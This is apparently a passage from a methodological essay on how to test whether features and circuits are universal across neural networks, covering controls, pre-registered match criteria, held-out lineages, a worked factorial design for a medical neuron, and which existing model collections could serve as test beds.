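When a method finds no match between two networks, either they differ or the method missed the match. To tell which, researchers should also test pairs that are very likely to match, such as two seeds from the same combination or, as an easier case, a base model and a lightly fine-tuned copy.

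Copies of a network that split partway through training are an intermediate case. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises experiments that tested how much training two copies must share before their final weights can be blended without raising the error much. After the split, the copies saw the same data in different orders. Copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 had to share the first 20% of training, while 3% was enough for a smaller network on an easier task. If a method can't match features between copies that split much later than these points, it is probably not sensitive enough to compare unrelated networks.

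Researchers also need pairs that should not match. Untrained networks are the obvious choice, since Usama and Chang found that they can score higher than trained ones. Another option is a network trained on damaged data, such as the transformer trained on random numbers. If a method also finds the feature in these networks, it is detecting something other than what the networks learned.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a match

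Models often have a feature to different degrees, so whether it counts as universal can depend on the cut-off. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on ordinary text with Muon scored 85 for the last digit. When it could see only two tokens at a time, it scored 41. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, scored 29, and a method based on counting which words occur together scored 27. All four have the feature if the cut-off is 25, but only one does if it is 50. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the scores could report either that the feature is universal or that it isn't.

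The matching rule should also specify which kind of correspondence it tests. Trott points out that claims about "the same" circuit can concern its function, position or time of appearance. If researchers predict that a head will appear in the middle layers and then count any head with the right function, they have tested an easier prediction than the one they made. Readers can spot such a change if the prediction was registered before the analysis, as Vicidomini reports doing for shared teachers.

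A prediction about a single feature is usually more informative than one about overall similarity. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and a hard one, which required combining several inputs. Networks trained to report both features had representations very close to those of networks trained to report only the easy one. Two networks could therefore have a high similarity score even if only one had learned the hard feature.

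### Testing on models that played no part in the design

Researchers usually adjust their methods while they work, for example by changing the layer or the number of autoencoder features, and this can make a method fit the models at hand. They can reduce this risk by reserving a whole lineage, applying the finished method to it once and reporting the result. Reserving single models is not enough, because a fine-tuned copy of a base model they have already used will inherit whatever the method was adjusted to find.

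The analysis should also keep related models together. For a graded score, a suitable statistical model is

score = μ + corpus + tokenizer + architecture + interactions + lineage + remainder

where all members of a lineage have the same lineage term, so twenty fine-tuned copies can't outvote one unrelated model. Each network trained from scratch without a teacher is its own lineage, but networks trained on one corpus still share that corpus's effect.

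For this reason, 24 runs on two corpora are a small sample of corpora. If a feature forms with both, then at 95% confidence it forms with more than about 22% of such corpora. If the 24 runs were instead split across 12 corpora, two runs each, and the feature formed reliably with all 12, the bound would rise to 78%. Both figures assume that the corpora are random draws from some population, which real corpora are not. Using many corpora gives a better estimate of how general a feature is, but the factorial design is better for separating causes.

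### A design for one feature

Suppose the claim is that language models trained on general English usually develop a medical neuron. The main rival claim is that this neuron forms only when a corpus contains an unusual amount of medical text.

The researchers choose two corpora with no documents in common. Medical abstracts make up 10% of the text in one, and medical text of any kind makes up less than 1% of the other. They use two tokenizers, one that keeps many medical words whole and one that splits them. They train a transformer and a recurrent network, both with feed-forward layers so that both have neurons to compare. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations of corpus, tokenizer and architecture make 24 runs.

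Before training, the researchers collect 1,000 medical passages and 1,000 non-medical ones from a source outside both corpora. They average each neuron's activity over a whole passage, so the models can split text into tokens differently. They use half the passages to pick the best neuron in each network and the other half to test it. The neuron counts as medical if its average activity is higher on a random medical passage than on a random non-medical one at least 90% of the time, and if setting it to zero harms predictions more on medical passages than on others. Untrained versions of the networks should fail this test.

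The prediction is that at least 9 of the 12 networks will have the neuron with each corpus, each tokenizer and each architecture. The following chances of passing rest on the assumption that the runs are independent.

| What is actually true | Chance that the prediction succeeds |
|---|---|
| The neuron forms in 90% of runs with every combination | At least 84% |
| It forms in 50% of runs with every combination | At most 7% |
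| It forms in 90% of runs with one corpus and 20% with the other | Less than 0.01% |
| It forms in 20% of runs that have both the medically poor corpus and the tokenizer that splits medical words, and in 90% of other runs | At most 6% |

The test is therefore severe against each single cause and against one combination of two causes. It could easily miss a failure limited to one of the eight combinations, because that would affect only three runs. Testing for such a failure would require more seeds for that combination.

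A failed prediction could also be informative. If 11 of the 12 networks trained on the medically rich corpus had the neuron but only 2 of the other 12 did, the corpus would be the likely cause. If the neuron were rare in both groups, the original may have been an accident of that network's random seed.

The cost is moderate for small models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight GPUs and cost an estimated $1,440. At that price, 24 runs would cost about $35,000, excluding failed runs, data preparation and analysis.

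### What existing models could test

These comparisons don't always require training new networks. Existing collections of networks differ in some of the relevant causes, though researchers have used some collections much more than others.

| Collection | What can differ | What often stays the same | Internal comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models with documented data | Seed, architecture, tokenizer | Corpus, especially the Pile | Neurons, autoencoder features and circuits, with partial agreement |
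| Models of one language each | Language, documents, tokenizer | Architecture, general subject matter | Word vectors that a rotation can align; largely the same circuit in one English and one Chinese model |
| Models trained only on old texts | Period and documents | Language, often transformer architecture | Apparently none that tests universality |
| Models of images, sound or video | Form of the data, objective, often architecture | The world that the data describe, captions in some cases | Weak agreement between images and text in large collections |

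Models with documented training data are the easiest to use, because researchers know which data they share. Most direct tests have used them, including the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. But so many of these models were trained on the Pile that they are better for testing whether convergence holds across architectures than across corpora. TokSuite is better for testing whether it holds across tokenizers.

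Comparing models trained on different languages is a better test of whether shared documents explain convergence. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports that a rotation can align the word vectors of different languages, so their overall arrangement must be similar. That doesn't establish that language models trained on those languages have the same circuits.

Recent models trained only on old texts might help separate features of language from features of the modern web. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model with the same architecture on 260 billion tokens of modern web text. According to its official description, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the second model was built for controlled comparison.

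Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers think they know about language models is really about the web. The older model does worse than its twin on average, but it comes close on basic language understanding and numeracy. On knowledge questions, removing those that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. These results concern only behaviour, so the two models could still reach similar scores in different ways. Nobody appears to have compared their features or circuits yet.

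The two corpora are not perfectly separate. Some later text got into the older one, since the model can produce details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and web text probably includes copies of many old books. The older corpus also has errors from automatic transcription. In a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional automatic transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If a feature appears only in the modern twin, the older model could lack it because of transcription errors rather than the period of its text.

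Researchers should use the base versions of talkie. Levine and colleagues made the chat version by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and then training it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement between the chat version and a modern assistant could therefore come from its training with modern models.

Several other models were trained on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish from before 1918, and describes the Ranke-4B models, which have four billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. A feature common to the Polish, Chinese and modern English models could hardly come from shared training documents.

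But an old cutoff date does not guarantee separate data. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. The later versions can draw on the same early texts as the first, so their corpora are not separate samples. MonadGPT imitates old writing but belongs to a modern model's lineage, because its developer made it by fine-tuning that model, as *Lüshi-1840* points out.

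### When models are too different to compare

Models with less in common test convergence more severely, but they are harder to compare fairly. Most methods require giving both models the same inputs. Comparing an English model with a Chinese one therefore requires translation, and translation errors can look like differences between the models. A question about television would be an unfair test of a model whose training text ends in 1930. Removing every input that either model handles badly would make the comparison fairer, but it could leave mostly material on which the models agree.

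The same measurement can also mean different things in models with different tokenizers. If a tokenizer keeps 457 whole, a classifier can read the last digit from the token's embedding only if the network has learned something about that number. If a tokenizer splits 457 into digits, the last token is 7, so the classifier can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about 457. Levine and colleagues avoid a similar problem with talkie by measuring predictions per byte of text instead of per token, but features have no equally simple common unit.

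These difficulties make a failed match less informative than a successful one. Let s be the probability that a method detects a match that really exists, and assume that it never reports a false one. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 from the earlier example, the ratio for a detected match is 0.9s/0.2s, which is 4.5 whatever the value of s. The ratio for a failure is

(1 − 0.9s) / (1 − 0.2s)

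With a perfect method, the ratio is 0.1/0.8, so a failure divides the odds in favour of universality by eight. If the method misses half of all real matches, the ratio is 0.55/0.9, and a failure divides the odds by only about 1.6.

Pairs of closely related models can't provide the right value of s for distant models, because a method may work well on close relatives and badly on other pairs. Researchers could instead train two very different networks on a task that requires a particular feature, then check whether the method detects it. Hermann and Lampinen did something similar when they trained networks on tasks that required recognising shape, texture or colour. A linear classifier could read the required feature in both architectures, so failing to find it in another network of either type would have been informative.

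### Small runs and large models

Small networks take little compute to train, so many combinations can be tested, but the results may not hold for large networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) used 20 seeds to study whether small classifiers of handwritten digits become alike when their training histories differ. The paper claims only that the effect exists in that setting, not that it must have the same size or mechanism in large modern networks.

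Some features are better suited to small runs than others. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appear after about 2 billion tokens, so a model the size of GPT-1914 would have plenty of time to develop them. In a survey of existing models, Fu and colleagues found that a classifier could read the last digit almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so small runs are a reasonable way to study what causes that feature, but they can't be used to test a feature that appears only in larger models.

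Repeating the whole design at a larger scale would be expensive. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model like talkie requires about 165 times as much computing as GPT-1914. At the price of GPT-1914's computing, that is about $240,000 per run, or $5.7 million for 24 runs. It would be cheaper to run the full design with small networks and then train a few large ones with combinations that differ in corpus, tokenizer and architecture. If the large networks' results match those of the small ones, the explanation probably carries over to the larger scale. If they don't, there will be too few large runs to tell why.

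### What a universality claim should report

Readers can judge how severe a comparison was only if they know how the researchers made it. A report of universality should include:

- The population that the claim covers, such as open transformers trained on English web text.
- What counts as the same feature or circuit, including any cut-off, and whether the researchers chose this before seeing the results.
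- Each model's corpus, tokenizer, architecture, base model and teacher, with "unknown" where there is no documentation.
- The number of separate lineages and corpora, as well as the number of models and pairs.
- How many features, layers and similarity scores the researchers tried before finding the match.
- Results for close relatives, untrained networks and shuffled inputs, obtained with the same method.
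- Which rival causes the comparison could have exposed, and which ones all the models still share.
- Runs that failed or that the researchers left out, and any changes to the plan. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* does this when it explains that its authors lowered a learning rate after the original setting made training fail.
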